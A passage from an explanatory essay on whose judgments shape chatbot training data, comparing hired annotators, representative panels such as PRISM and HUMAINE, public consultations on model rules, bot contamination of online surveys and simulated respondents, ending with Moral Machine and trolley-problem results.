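The published demographics of these workers come from small voluntary surveys. At OpenAI, 19 of about 40 contractors replied. Of those, 22 percent were Filipino, 22 percent were Bangladeshi and 17 percent, or three people, were American. The rest came from seven other countries.

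Anthropic surveyed its general and select workers separately. Its two 2022 papers give identical figures for 115 general workers, so the figures almost certainly come from a single survey.

| | OpenAI contractors | Anthropic general workers | Anthropic select workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 19 | 115 | 28 |
| Female | 44% | 52% | 46% |
| Under 35 | 74% | 25% | 46% |
| 45 or older | 16% | 39% | 11% |
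| University or college degree | 89% | 64% | 71% |

All three groups were more educated than the American public. Ganguli and colleagues compared their workers with US Census data, in which 32.9 percent of people have at least a college degree. The groups were fairly balanced by sex, and far closer to the population in this respect than the Moral Machine's visitors were.

A survey of workers gives each person equal weight, even when a few of them produce most of the data. About 50 of the 324 people on Anthropic's red team produced about 80 percent of the attacks. The survey was anonymous and separate from the work, so nobody can tell whether those 50 were mostly men or women, or young or old. Even if the 115 respondents had matched the American population perfectly, the data could still have reflected a small and unusual group.

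The InstructGPT paper is franker than most later documents about whose preferences it used, in a section headed "Who are we aligning to?" Ouyang and colleagues write that they aligned the model to the preferences of a set of contractors, and that the instructions, the paid setting and the employer's identity influenced those preferences. Their stated goal was to show that the method can align a model to a specific group of people for a specific application, and they do not claim that the contractors, the researchers or the customers were the right source of preferences. They kept the team small to make close communication easier, and they acknowledge that it was clearly not representative of everyone who would use or be affected by the models. They also suggest that when a text mainly affects a minority group, developers may want to give more weight to annotators from that group.

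This candour strengthens the case for hired annotators. Outsiders can assess the modest claim that a model follows about 40 contractors' reading of a company's instructions, if the company publishes the instructions and describes the contractors. They would need much more evidence about who answered to assess a claim that the model follows "human values".

Google published similar information for its chatbot in *LaMDA* (Thoppilan et al., 2022). People aged 25 to 34 were over-represented among the crowdworkers, as Google expected from how it recruited them, and the pool may not have reflected the chatbot's users. A hired pool can be more varied than these pools. In *STAR* (2024), a red-teaming study whose participants all lived in the United States, 24 percent were Black and 55 percent white, compared with 9 percent and 82 percent of Anthropic's 115 respondents.

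Researchers have also hired crowds to produce datasets of moral judgments. For Social Chemistry 101, published in 2020, paid crowdworkers wrote rules of thumb about everyday situations and labelled them, for instance by how many people would probably agree. That dataset and others like it were used a year later to train Delphi, a model that gave verdicts on short descriptions of conduct. The comparison with exam marking fits these projects badly, because the workers had instructions about form but supplied the moral content themselves. Screening can remove people who write unclear rules, and training can teach the others to write better ones, but neither makes the rules typical of a wider society.

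### Who does the work now

Since those early papers, the work has spread across a large industry of contractors. SOMO, a Dutch organisation that studies multinational companies, counted 30 firms that supply data work to the big technology companies. Google and Microsoft each used 15 of them. Some, such as Appen, TELUS Digital and Sama, employ or contract workers to deliver a service. Others, including Scale AI, Mercor and Clickworker, run platforms where many people take on individual projects or tasks. Twenty of the 30 are headquartered in the United States, but much of the labour takes place in poorer countries, where wages are lower.

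#### What companies disclose

Companies publish very little about these workers. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) examined the documents that accompanied six model families: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. Almost all the detail about annotators came from 2022 and 2023.

- OpenAI published nothing further about how it selects annotators in its documents for GPT-4 and later models, up to GPT-5 in August 2025.
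- Meta described tests of reading, writing and agreement with its guidelines for Llama 2, though these may have applied only to people who wrote sample answers. It gave no number of annotators and no demographics.
- Google said that it considered diversity of gender presentation, age, race and ethnicity for "certain" data projects on the first Gemini, without saying whether these included preference data.
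- Anthropic stated for Claude 3 that it works with several data work platforms, which engage and manage the workers, and it made a similar statement for Claude 4 in May 2025.
- Chalkidis found no information at all about the selection of annotators for Gemma or Qwen.

Chalkidis suggests that companies may be silent about their annotators because they are guarding secrets, have nothing new to report, or now rely more on feedback from other models. Some recent documents don't mention whether the developer used human preference data, so an outsider can't tell whether a company has stopped describing its annotators or has largely stopped using them.

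Disclosure is also poor more generally. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, one of which covers the instructions that companies give to data workers. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, though the two averages aren't strictly comparable because the team changed many of the indicators and added companies. But most of the companies scored in both years did worse in 2025, and training data was among the subjects on which companies disclosed least.

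#### What researchers and reporters found

Outsiders have tried to fill the gap by asking the workers. One of the fullest accounts of the American workforce is *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, published in September 2025 by AWU-CWA, a union of workers at Google's parent company, and TechEquity, an advocacy group. They surveyed 160 American data workers at 28 vendors and interviewed 15 of them. The vendors with the most respondents were Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize. The median wage was $15 an hour. Of those who gave their gender, 52 percent were women and 39 percent men, and 80 percent of those who gave their race or ethnicity were white. A third of respondents reported a disability, and several interviewees said they could do the job only because they could work from home on flexible hours.

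*Data Work in Egypt* (2026) surveyed a very different group of workers. Of these, 76 percent were men, 74 percent were between 18 and 34, and 60 percent had a science or technical degree. They spent an average of 12.3 hours a week on the platforms, and three in four depended on the income to pay their bills.

Neither survey used a random sample. The American one spread through social media and worker networks, and people with complaints may have been more likely to answer a union's questions. Its respondents included content moderators and people who rate search results, so many may never have compared two chatbot replies. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) describes a survey in Kenya with a similar limitation, because it reached workers through a messaging channel that a local workers' collective had organised. Researchers have no list of all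 data workers to sample from, and the companies that could supply one have not done so.

Even with these weaknesses, the surveys make it implausible that annotators are a single population. If a laboratory moved a project from a vendor in the United States to one in Egypt, its annotators could go from half women to three-quarters men. Laboratories rarely say which vendor did which job, so outsiders would not know that the pool had changed.

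Pay varies just as widely. In 2023 *TIME* reported that workers in Kenya had typically earned less than $2 an hour for screening offensive text for OpenAI, as UCLA Anderson Review recounts. That work was separate from the InstructGPT contractors' comparisons. Pay can also differ within a project. *The Nation* (2025) found that some people rating Google's AI for GlobalLogic were hired through staffing agencies and earned about two-thirds of what their colleagues did.

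#### The move toward specialists

Vendors such as Mercor, Surge AI and Turing now recruit credentialed professionals, including doctors, lawyers and software engineers, because general annotators can miss errors. In Anthropic's 2022 data, crowdworkers often preferred replies with web addresses that didn't work, even though Bai and colleagues had told them to reward only helpful and honest replies. Annotators who miss a dead link will probably also miss a wrong drug dose or a subtle fault in a program.

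The case for selected annotators is most persuasive for questions like these, where expertise clearly matters more than resemblance to the public. But a cardiologist's training has no bearing on whether a chatbot should joke about religion. Credentialed specialists are also more educated, and probably better paid, than most of a chatbot's users. If a developer gives the same specialists both kinds of question because they are already under contract, it gets expert answers to the medical questions and unrepresentative opinions on the rest.

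Not everyone in the industry is a specialist. About a fifth of respondents to the American survey worked as independent contractors, an arrangement often associated with highly paid experts, but their median wage was about $20.50 an hour. AWU-CWA and TechEquity conclude that vendors also use this arrangement for ordinary work. The laboratories don't publish a breakdown of their annotators, so we don't know how much preference data now comes from specialists.

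### When there is no answer key

The main objection to this approach is that many comparisons have no correct answer. For most tasks in OpenAI's final evaluations, for example, contractors had to favour the more truthful and harmless reply. They could make an exception if the other reply was much more helpful, was only slightly less truthful or harmless, and did not concern a high-stakes subject such as medical or legal advice. Two contractors could follow this rule carefully and still choose differently because they weigh helpfulness and harm differently. For borderline cases, OpenAI told them to consider which reply they would rather receive from a customer assistant, which comes close to asking for a personal preference.

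Defenders of hired annotators can reply that the standard in such cases is the developer's to set. A company has to decide how its product behaves, just as a newspaper decides what it will print, and it may reasonably hire people to carry out that decision. If the rule is vague, the company should make it more precise. The annotators' backgrounds then matter less, and critics know whom to hold responsible. An outsider who thinks the company puts too much weight on avoiding offence can argue with the company about its policy instead of guessing at the opinions of anonymous contractors.

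This reply only works if the company publishes the standard, including the rulings on hard cases that researchers give annotators in private chat channels. Companies have rarely done so. Among the six model families Chalkidis examined, only OpenAI's 2022 project shared its annotation guidelines as a full document, while Anthropic published excerpts and screenshots. For half of the families, there was no documentation of who had chosen the objectives. Published principles for a model's behaviour, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude, help readers understand what a company wants but don't show what it told its annotators.

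Coyne warns of a related problem, which he compares to laundering responsibility. A company might choose annotators because they agree with its own staff, then present its model as reflecting the judgment of independent people. If the model causes harm, the annotators appear to be to blame, although the company made the important decisions. Publishing the standard and the selection test would make this harder.

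The reply also assumes that annotators have the training and time to apply the standard, and the American survey gives reason to doubt this. Of its respondents, 87 percent said they were regularly assigned tasks they hadn't been adequately trained for. More than half of those whose tasks came with an estimated completion time felt it was often too short for accurate work. The median respondent had been with their employer for a year. The complaints come from a self-selected group, but they concern the conditions an exam board would try to guarantee for its markers. Annotators who don't understand a rule, or have no time to consult it, have to fall back on their own judgment, so who they are matters again, even though the company intended them only to apply its policy.

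Not all developers have wanted annotators to apply a company standard. Bai and colleagues mostly let their workers interpret "helpful" and "harmful" as they saw fit, and hoped to benefit from diverse data and the "wisdom of the crowd". They can't defend the make-up of their pool by saying that the workers were applying Anthropic's policy, because the workers mostly decided for themselves what those terms meant. That defence fits OpenAI's project better, though not perfectly, because its instructions left much to the contractors.

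Coyne recommends dividing the work. A developer could ask screened annotators whether a reply contains a false claim or breaks a stated rule, and ask a different group what the rule should be. This would keep the advantages of a trained workforce for questions that people can be trained to answer. It would also require developers to admit which of their questions are about policy, and most developers don't currently publish their questions.

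The table compares the Moral Machine's visitors with InstructGPT's contractors and the American workers whom AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed.

| | Moral Machine | InstructGPT | US data workers, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Anyone who visited the site | About 40 contractors from Upwork and Scale AI, chosen by a screening test | Hired by 28 vendors; surveyed through social media and worker networks |
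| Pay | None | Rate not given; 17 of 19 respondents agreed it was fair | Median of $15 an hour |
| Known demographics | 27% female; mostly in their 20s and 30s | 44% female; 74% under 35; 89% with a degree | 52% women; 80% white; 34% with a disability |
| Basis for these figures | Optional survey of about a quarter of visitors | 19 voluntary replies | 160 voluntary replies |
| Main gaps | Personal details of the other three-quarters | The contractors who did not reply, and who made which comparisons | Size of the whole workforce, how vendors select it, and which models it worked on |

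## The case for a sample that mirrors the population

People of every age, religion and political view use the same few chatbots, and some of their questions are about contested issues such as abortion and immigration. Advocates of representative sampling argue that a small workforce or a single online community shouldn't determine how those chatbots answer everyone else. They want the people whose preferences shape a chatbot's answers to resemble the people who use it. More modestly, they want anyone who collects preference data to record who gave each answer. Other researchers can then measure how unrepresentative the pool is and check whether different respondents would have changed the result, although the record doesn't correct the imbalance.

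Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, criticise datasets that pool answers from unidentified people and treat the result as the view of a "generic human". They also see participation as a matter of justice, because people have specialised knowledge of what their own communities need. They gave participants no guidelines on what makes a good reply because they wanted to record disagreement.

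### Who took part in PRISM

In November and December 2023, Kirk and colleagues surveyed 1,500 people about themselves and about how an AI system should behave. Of these, 1,396 then had a total of 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. All the participants were recruited through Prolific, a platform where people sign up for paid research, and were paid £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average.

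The paper's participants were born in 75 countries but lived in only 38. The abstract's phrase "from 75 countries" refers to countries of birth. Nineteen participants were born in Nigeria and nine in India, for example, but none of them still lived there. The researchers tried to exclude expatriates by admitting only people whose Prolific records showed the same country of birth and residence, but 12 percent of participants named two different countries in the survey.

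For the United Kingdom and the United States, the researchers bought samples that Prolific matches to simplified census figures on age, ethnicity and gender, recruiting 341 people in the UK and 386 in the US. For the rest of the world, they opened separate studies, nearly all for single countries, and limited the places in each so that the countries with the most Prolific members wouldn't dominate the sample. They balanced these studies by gender where they could.

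The quotas could only recruit people who were on Prolific. About 70 percent of the members who passed the screening lived in the UK or the US, and every eligible African member lived in South Africa. The final sample had almost equal numbers of men and women, but 65 percent were white, 59 percent had a university degree and only 7 percent were 65 or older. Nearly half lived in the UK or the US.

PRISM does much better at recording who its raters are. Each rating has a code that links it to a profile of the rater, which includes their age, religion, education and a description of their values in their own words. A researcher who thinks PRISM has too many Americans can remove their ratings and see how the results change. Nobody can do that with Chatbot Arena's public vote log, which has no personal details.

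### Participants chose the subjects

PRISM's participants also chose what to talk about. Kirk and colleagues asked each of them to have six conversations: two about anything, two about something that reflected their values, and two about something people in their community or country would disagree on. Participants began each conversation with a message, received replies from up to four models, and rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a number from 1 to 100. They then continued the conversation with the model they had rated highest. The ratings show how strongly someone preferred a reply, which a simple choice between two replies does not, but two people who like a reply equally may rate it differently.

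In the first of three case studies, the researchers grouped most of the opening messages into 22 topics and tested whether a participant's gender, age, ethnicity, religion or region of birth predicted the topic. After accounting for the type of conversation, they found that 11 percent of the links they tested were statistically significant, compared with about 1 percent expected by chance. Women and non-binary people discussed gender and LGBTQ+ issues more than men did, older people discussed elections and travel more than younger people did, and participants from the US asked about abortion more than those from any other region.

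The groups still overlapped a lot. Of the clusters of very similar messages, 84 percent were at least as demographically mixed as random sampling would have made them. For instance, seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked whether God exists. People who asked the same question still liked different replies, so differences in subject matter don't explain all of the disagreement.

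Letting participants choose their own topics makes groups harder to compare. If older people ask about travel more often and a model gives poor travel advice, its low rating among older people may have little to do with their values. But free choice also lets participants raise subjects that the researchers would not have thought of, which a fixed list of questions does not.

### How the choice of sample changes the winner

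For the second case study, Kirk and colleagues ranked the 21 models using 1,246 participants who had completed equal numbers of each type of conversation. When they repeatedly drew random samples of 100 of these people, the scores of the top ten models varied too much to give a clear order. Restricting the sample to one region moved some models several places. Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among US participants, a small Llama model fell seven among those in Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven among those in Africa.

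The regional results are weaker evidence than they look because the whole dataset has only 60 people born in Asia and 118 born in Africa, most of them in South Africa. Random groups of 100 produce unstable rankings, so some of the regional shifts in ranking could be due to chance. The US results come from a larger group.

Rankings also depended on the subject of the conversation. Zephyr 7B, a small open model, did well on controversial subjects and poorly in unguided conversations, while Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern. OpenAI's GPT models ranked much lower in PRISM than in Chatbot Arena, and Zephyr 7B ranked much higher. PRISM's more varied participants could explain the difference, but they also discussed different things and had different incentives. These models are now old, so the ranking itself is of little use, but rankings of newer models may well also depend on who is asked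 and what they discuss.

The third case study is the most direct test of the case for representative sampling. It works in four steps.

1. The researchers draw a group of people who will choose a model for everyone. Some groups are random draws of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from a census-matched sample. Others contain 100 men, 100 white people or 100 people aged 45 and over.
2. The group chooses the model with the highest average rating among its members.
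3. The researchers impose that model on a wider population and measure how satisfied people are. One measure is the average rating they give the model, and the other is how often they rate it top when it is one of the models they see.
4. They repeat the draw many times and compare the results of each way of choosing the group.

An example shows why the group matters. Suppose 80 percent of users rate model A at 70 and model B at 66, while the other 20 percent rate A at 40 and B at 70.

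A's average = 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 40 = 64

B's average = 0.8 × 66 + 0.2 × 70 = 66.8

B gives each member of the majority 4 points less than A and each member of the minority 30 points more. A panel drawn only from the majority therefore chooses A, although B is better on average for the whole population. A random panel can also make the wrong choice, because it chooses B only if more than about 12 percent of its members belong to the minority. More than a third of random panels of ten people would include too few minority members and choose A, compared with about 1 percent of random panels of 100.

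The real results broadly fit this pattern. Smaller random groups were more likely to choose a model that left people less satisfied. In the US, groups of 100 men gave the population worse outcomes than groups of 100 drawn from the whole sample.

Groups of 100 white Americans chose models that gave the US population slightly better average outcomes than the models chosen by 100 representative people, which complicates the argument. Non-white participants, however, were worse off under the white groups' choices. Part of the reason for the higher average may be that the sample standing in for the US population was still whiter than the country, even after the researchers dropped some participants to bring it closer to the census.

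No sample could have chosen a model that satisfied everyone, since even the most popular model in the US had only a 45 percent chance of being someone's top choice when shown with three others chosen at random. The panels also chose between finished models, so their choices don't show whether differences between respondents would carry over into a newly trained one.

### Representative people, narrow choices

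A well-chosen sample can still produce poor data if the replies people choose between are too similar. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025), a Meta-led project, gives the example of someone who tells a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. If every reply is secular, their choice can't show that they would have preferred one that drew on their faith.

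The team tested this by surveying 15,000 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India, whom the polling company YouGov recruited to be nationally representative. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, such as requests for writing help or travel advice, with four replies to each. One was an ordinary reply from a Llama model, and the team had prepared the other three to differ in their values. For most prompts, those three varied on one of two scales from research on the World Values Survey: from traditional and religious to secular and rational, or from emphasizing economic and physical security to emphasizing self-expression.

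People in all five countries varied widely on both scales. When the team put the same prompts to 21 language models in English, nearly all the answers were secular and self-expressive, and their range covered only 41 percent of people's preferences. The main analysis left out cases where someone chose the ordinary Llama reply, so people may be somewhat closer to the models than this figure suggests. The models' tendency toward secular and self-expressive answers was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models gave more traditional answers in Hindi.

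This is a criticism of PRISM, whose participants chose between replies from 21 models that tended to express similar values. Zhang and colleagues found that standard training methods had trouble learning the missing preferences from PRISM. To address this, they asked one model to write four replies together "that represent diverse values". The share of sets with at least one traditional reply rose from 15 to 60 percent, and the share with at least one reply that emphasised security rose from 30 to 53 percent.

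They used this method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by people in the same five countries. The samples are balanced on age, gender and ethnicity. At least ten people judged each of more than 2,500 sets of replies, so researchers can see how far people disagree about the same choice.

Community Alignment covers far fewer countries than PRISM, but in much more depth. *PLURAL* (2026), which introduces a newer dataset about values in several countries, criticizes PRISM for leaning heavily towards the West and having too little data to adapt a model to a particular country. PRISM has nine participants born in India and one born in Brazil. The *PLURAL* dataset has about 18,000 rows for each of these countries. Community Alignment has about 54,000 rows for India and 33,000 for Brazil, even counting only the conversations that participants started themselves.

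### Asking the public about a model's rules

Some developers have asked members of the public to help write a model's rules as well as judge its replies. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, ran Collective Constitutional AI, in which about 1,000 American adults proposed and voted on principles for a chatbot. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the result. The research later led to a small change in a deployed model, Claude 3, whose model card reports an added principle on respect for disability rights.

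For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI consulted about 1,000 people in 19 countries about its Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave. Each person ranked replies to between 5 and 20 prompts and explained their choices. About a third of them lived in the US, and all had to read English. OpenAI chose the prompts, and it wrote most of the replies to cover a realistic range of opinions, much as the Meta team did.

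OpenAI then had its model GPT-5 Thinking rank the same replies according to the Spec. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80 percent of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80 percent figure measures agreement with one model's reading of the Spec. Because that model had already learned from data on human preferences, some of the agreement may come from its training rather than from the text of the Spec.

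The research team turned the disagreements into proposed amendments, and an internal review adopted some, postponed some and rejected others. Nobody asked the participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant. In Coyne's terms, their answers were evidence for a decision that OpenAI made itself, and the company lists doubts about legitimacy among the project's limitations. OpenAI promised to include the adopted changes in the next version of the Spec, which would change the rules for deployed models, but it reported no measurement of how the models' behaviour changed. The company says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is still investing in this kind of consultation.

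The Collective Intelligence Project also runs Global Dialogues, a series of international consultations about AI. Its *How the World Lives with AI* reports on seven rounds with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. It found that 58 percent trusted AI chatbots more than their elected representatives, and 67 percent used AI for emotional support at least once a month. The organisation's figures for 2025 don't agree, since its *Democracy and AI* counts six rounds and more than 10,000 participants.

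The organisation describes its respondents as a representative sample of the globe, which may be reasonable for a worldwide total but can't hold for individual countries. The eighth round, which asked how to share the wealth that AI creates, reached 1,041 people in 64 countries, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge*. That is an average of 16 people per country. Even with random selection, a result of 50 percent among 16 people would have a margin of error of about 25 percentage points.

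The effect of the public datasets on deployed models is harder to trace. Any developer can download PRISM or Community Alignment, but companies disclose so little about their training data that outsiders generally can't tell who has used them.

### Balanced panels for testing models

Researchers can also use representative samples to evaluate finished models. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes HUMAINE, a public ranking designed as an alternative to Chatbot Arena. All three researchers work for Prolific, which sells access to the kind of participants they used. They recruited 23,404 people in the UK and the US, who compared 28 models. Each participant chose a subject, sent the same three or more messages to two unnamed models, and then said which was better overall and on four specific qualities.

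Petrova and colleagues set up 22 groups based on place, age, ethnicity and politics, instead of recruiting a sample that mirrored either country's population. They collected between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons from each group. For the overall ranking, they weighted the results to match census figures.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first overall, with an estimated 95.6 percent probability of being the best of the 28 models on this measure. Rankings varied most by age. A model's rank in one age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age, but fifth among Americans and tenth among Britons aged 55 and over. Rankings from a website whose visitors are mostly young would have placed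 it too high for older users.

A balanced panel was less useful for judging safety. When Petrova and colleagues asked which model was better on "Trust, Ethics & Safety", 65 percent of answers were ties, compared with 10 percent when they asked which was better overall. Most participants had asked for information on everyday subjects such as health, sport and cooking, which gave the models few chances to behave badly. Better sampling can't solve this problem if the quality being judged never comes up in the conversations.

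### What the quotas leave out

All of these projects match their participants to a population on only a few characteristics.

| Sample | Where | Matched or balanced on |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM's census-matched samples | UK and US | Age, ethnicity, gender |
| The YouGov survey for Community Alignment | US, France, Italy, Brazil, India | Age, gender, education, region; race in the US only |
| HUMAINE | UK and US | Age, ethnicity, politics |

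None of them matched people on their experience of AI or their attitude to it. *Chain of Alignment* (2024) used Prolific to recruit a sample that matched American adults on gender, age and political party. It matched well on age, but 69 percent of participants were white, compared with 58 percent of the population, and 31 percent were Protestant, compared with 46 percent. Participants were also more optimistic about AI than the public, which could easily affect how they think a chatbot should behave.

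As researchers add quotas, a sample soon becomes too small to fill them all. Kirk and colleagues found that an exact match to the census would have required 0.83 of a Black woman aged 18 to 24. They had no Asian women aged 45 to 54, so no adjustment could include their views. Removing participants to improve the match shrank the UK sample to 243 people and the US sample to 230, and some groups were still about 7 percentage points too large or too small. The researchers note that a smaller sample is also likely to be less representative on characteristics they didn't measure.

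HUMAINE recruits extra people from small groups, which helps, but only for groups that researchers have decided to count. It has a category for Asian Americans but not for religious Asian American women over 55. Nearly all of these samples also depend on volunteers from online panels. PRISM's participants needed fluent English and a computer, since the task didn't work on a phone, and most had already used a language model. People who avoid AI are also affected by it, but they have little reason to sign up to talk to chatbots for £9 an hour.

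The samples still have value despite these faults. PRISM's participants are far more varied than InstructGPT's 40 contractors, and its published tables show where the sample falls short. Kirk and colleagues put "representative" in quotation marks when they discuss their samples.

### Respondents who may not be people

Online panels have to trust that each respondent is the person described in their profile. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) argues that researchers can no longer assume a coherent answer comes from a human. He built a program that uses a language model to fill in surveys on its own, and it evaded detection 99.8 percent of the time, according to 404 Media's *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely Breaks the Online Surveys*.

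This would be a serious problem for preference data. Someone could use a program to pose as a 70-year-old Protestant, fill a hard-to-fill quota, and collect the payment. The developer would then train a model on another model's answers, labelled as the preferences of an older religious person.

In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood has shown what a program can do, not what is happening on real panels. They separate three problems: people who use a chatbot to help with their answers, programs that complete a survey when someone gives them the link, and programs that run a panel account without human help. Westwood demonstrated the second. The third is harder, they argue, because platforms such as Prolific check members' devices and track their behaviour across surveys. The journal that published Westwood's article rejected the reply. One of the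 five authors works for Prolific and another has advised it.

*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, a study funded by Prolific, tried to measure how many survey respondents are automated. It covers 5,200 respondents in 13 samples. The researchers' detector flagged between 11 and 16 percent of respondents on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where Anthropic found many of its early annotators, and no more than 1 percent on any other platform. The flagged answers were poor, while modern chatbots did better than humans on most of the study's measures of quality, which suggests that the flagged answers came from old-fashioned survey bots.

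Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that in an earlier test the detector correctly classified all 125 surveys completed by AI and all 124 completed by humans. It also reports Westwood's objections that Prolific has a financial interest in the result and hasn't let outside researchers examine the detector. Rothschild and colleagues criticize Westwood for withholding his program's code. Outsiders can't fully check either claim, so the low figures are reassuring but not conclusive. They could also go out of date quickly as AI agents improve.

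People who use chatbots to help with their answers are probably a more common problem. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) cites research in which up to 24 percent of crowdworkers used a language model after researchers asked them not to. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports a pilot study on Prolific in which 45 percent of participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open-ended question. Copying and pasting is a sign of chatbot use but not proof, since people also copy text for other reasons.

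The risk that participants will use a chatbot depends on the task. Doing so saves them more effort when they have to write an opening message, a description of their values or a justification than when they only have to click on the better of two replies. PRISM required a good deal of writing, and Kirk and colleagues told participants that they would not be paid if they used a language model. The researchers later read 100 of the texts and judged that people had written all of them, but they had no technical means of preventing cheating.

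### Simulating the people who are missing

Other researchers want to use language models as respondents on purpose. Jacy Reese Anthis and colleagues make the case for this in *Position* (2025). Representative samples are difficult and expensive to recruit, and many of the people researchers contact don't answer. A model that could predict how a group would respond might fill some of these gaps and let researchers test questions cheaply before putting them to people.

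*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 45 language models could predict the way each group's answers would divide between the options. It combined 20 datasets, including the Moral Machine, with human answers from more than 130 countries. A score of 100 means a perfect prediction, and 0 means the model did no better than assuming an equal split.

Suppose that 70 percent of a group answers yes to a question and 30 percent answers no. Predicting an equal split would be wrong by 20 percentage points. A model that predicted 58 percent yes would be wrong by 12 points, so it would remove 8 of the 20 points of error and score about 40. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had an average score of 40.8. Ten models scored below 0, meaning their predictions were less accurate than assuming an equal split.

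The models predicted answers to ordinary opinion surveys better than choices in moral dilemmas such as the Moral Machine's. They also did worse when Hu and colleagues asked about a particular group instead of a general population. The five leading models' average score fell by 9.9 points for groups defined by religiosity and 5.0 for political groups, but only 1.5 for age groups and 1.2 for gender. The team had picked questions on which groups differed most, so the usual loss is probably smaller. A developer who used the models to simulate the religious people missing from an online panel would still be relying on them where they were least accurate.

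Much more capable models have appeared since this test, and they probably do better, because scores rose with model size and were closely linked to performance on a test of knowledge and reasoning. But *Psychometric applications of generative artificial intelligence*, a review from September 2026, still warns that simulated answers can vary less than human ones and can't replace human samples for estimating differences between groups.

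The training that turns a language model into a chatbot may be part of the cause. Hu and colleagues compared 13 models before and after this training. The training improved predictions by up to 40 points on questions where most people agreed, but the benefit shrank steadily as people disagreed more. On the most divisive questions, where it matters most who answers, the trained models did worse than the originals.

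## How much answers differ between groups of respondents

Volunteers, hired annotators and balanced panels all leave people out. This distorts a result only if the missing people would have answered differently, so how much groups differ has to be settled before any other dispute about respondents. If everyone answered alike, a developer could hire whoever did the work best, and no sample would need correcting.

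For a single group, the distortion is a simple product:

error = (group's share of the pool − its share of the population) × (group's answer − everyone else's answer)

In the hypothetical town, daily chatbot users made up 75 percent of the panel but only 20 percent of the adults, and they were 50 percentage points more likely than everyone else to say yes. The error was therefore 0.55 × 50, or 27.5 percentage points. Researchers can often look up how much a group's share of the population differs from its share of the panel, at least for age and sex. They have to measure how much the group's answers differ from everyone else's, and that difference varies a great deal from one kind of question to another.

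### Crash dilemmas and trolley problems

Awad and colleagues tested whether age, gender, education, income, politics and religion affected people's answers on the Moral Machine. They used the optional survey to estimate each trait's effect on each of the nine preferences, holding the other traits constant. Every effect was less than 10 percentage points in the chance of making a particular choice. Gender and religion had the most noticeable effects. Women favoured female characters more strongly than men did, and religious respondents were more inclined to spare humans over pets. The team also split respondents into two groups on each trait, and both groups always leaned the same way.

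Given these results, the crowd's gender mix can have caused only a small error. Men were about 71 percent of the survey takers but are about half of the population, so even a 10-point gap between men and women would shift an overall share by only about 2 points. A shift that size matters little for the preference for the young, which about three in four choices supported, but it matters more for the preference for letting the car stay on course, where the split was 53 to 47.

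The calculation assumes that the women who visited the site think like women in general. But men and women who choose to play a game about driverless cars may resemble each other more than men and women in general do.

Answers varied more by country than by personal traits. Awad and colleagues found three clusters of countries, and the countries within each cluster had similar results on the nine preferences.

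| Cluster | Examples | How it stood out |
|---|---|---|
| Western | North America and many European countries | Stronger preference for the young than in the Eastern cluster |
| Eastern | Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia | Much weaker preference for the young and for people of high status |
| Southern | Latin America, France and some French territories | Strong preference for the young, women and the fit; weaker preference for humans over pets |

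Only the preferences for pedestrians over passengers and for people crossing legally were about equally strong in all three clusters. The team compared the clusters on a scale based on how much countries vary, so a preference that is weak compared with other countries can still be clear in absolute terms, as Japan's preference for saving more lives is. Some of the gaps may also arise because the site attracted different kinds of people in different countries.

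The same website later offered three versions of the trolley problem, which asks whether to kill one person to save five. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries by 70,000 participants* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) covers the answers from countries with at least 200 respondents. In the first version, a man can divert a runaway trolley onto a track where it will kill one worker instead of five. In the second, the diverted trolley stops only because it hits the one worker. In the third, the man has to push someone off a footbridge to stop the trolley. On average across countries, 81 percent of respondents chose to sacrifice one person in the first version, 72 percent in the second and 51 percent in the third.

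The order was the same in all 42 countries, but the percentages varied widely, especially for the footbridge. Earlier researchers had often compared the United States with China or Japan, and comparing only those countries overstates the gap between East and West. Awad and colleagues found that Americans were among the Westerners most willing to sacrifice one person, while Chinese and Japanese respondents were among the least willing in Asia.

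The order of the three versions is probably more reliable than the percentages, because a skewed sample can give the wrong level of support but still give the right order if every group ranks the options the same way. The team estimates that a third of its participants were young, college-educated men. Other research has found that people born after 1990 accept footbridge-type sacrifices more readily than earlier generations did, so a young crowd may have raised the 51 percent.

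### Unsafe chats and offensive comments

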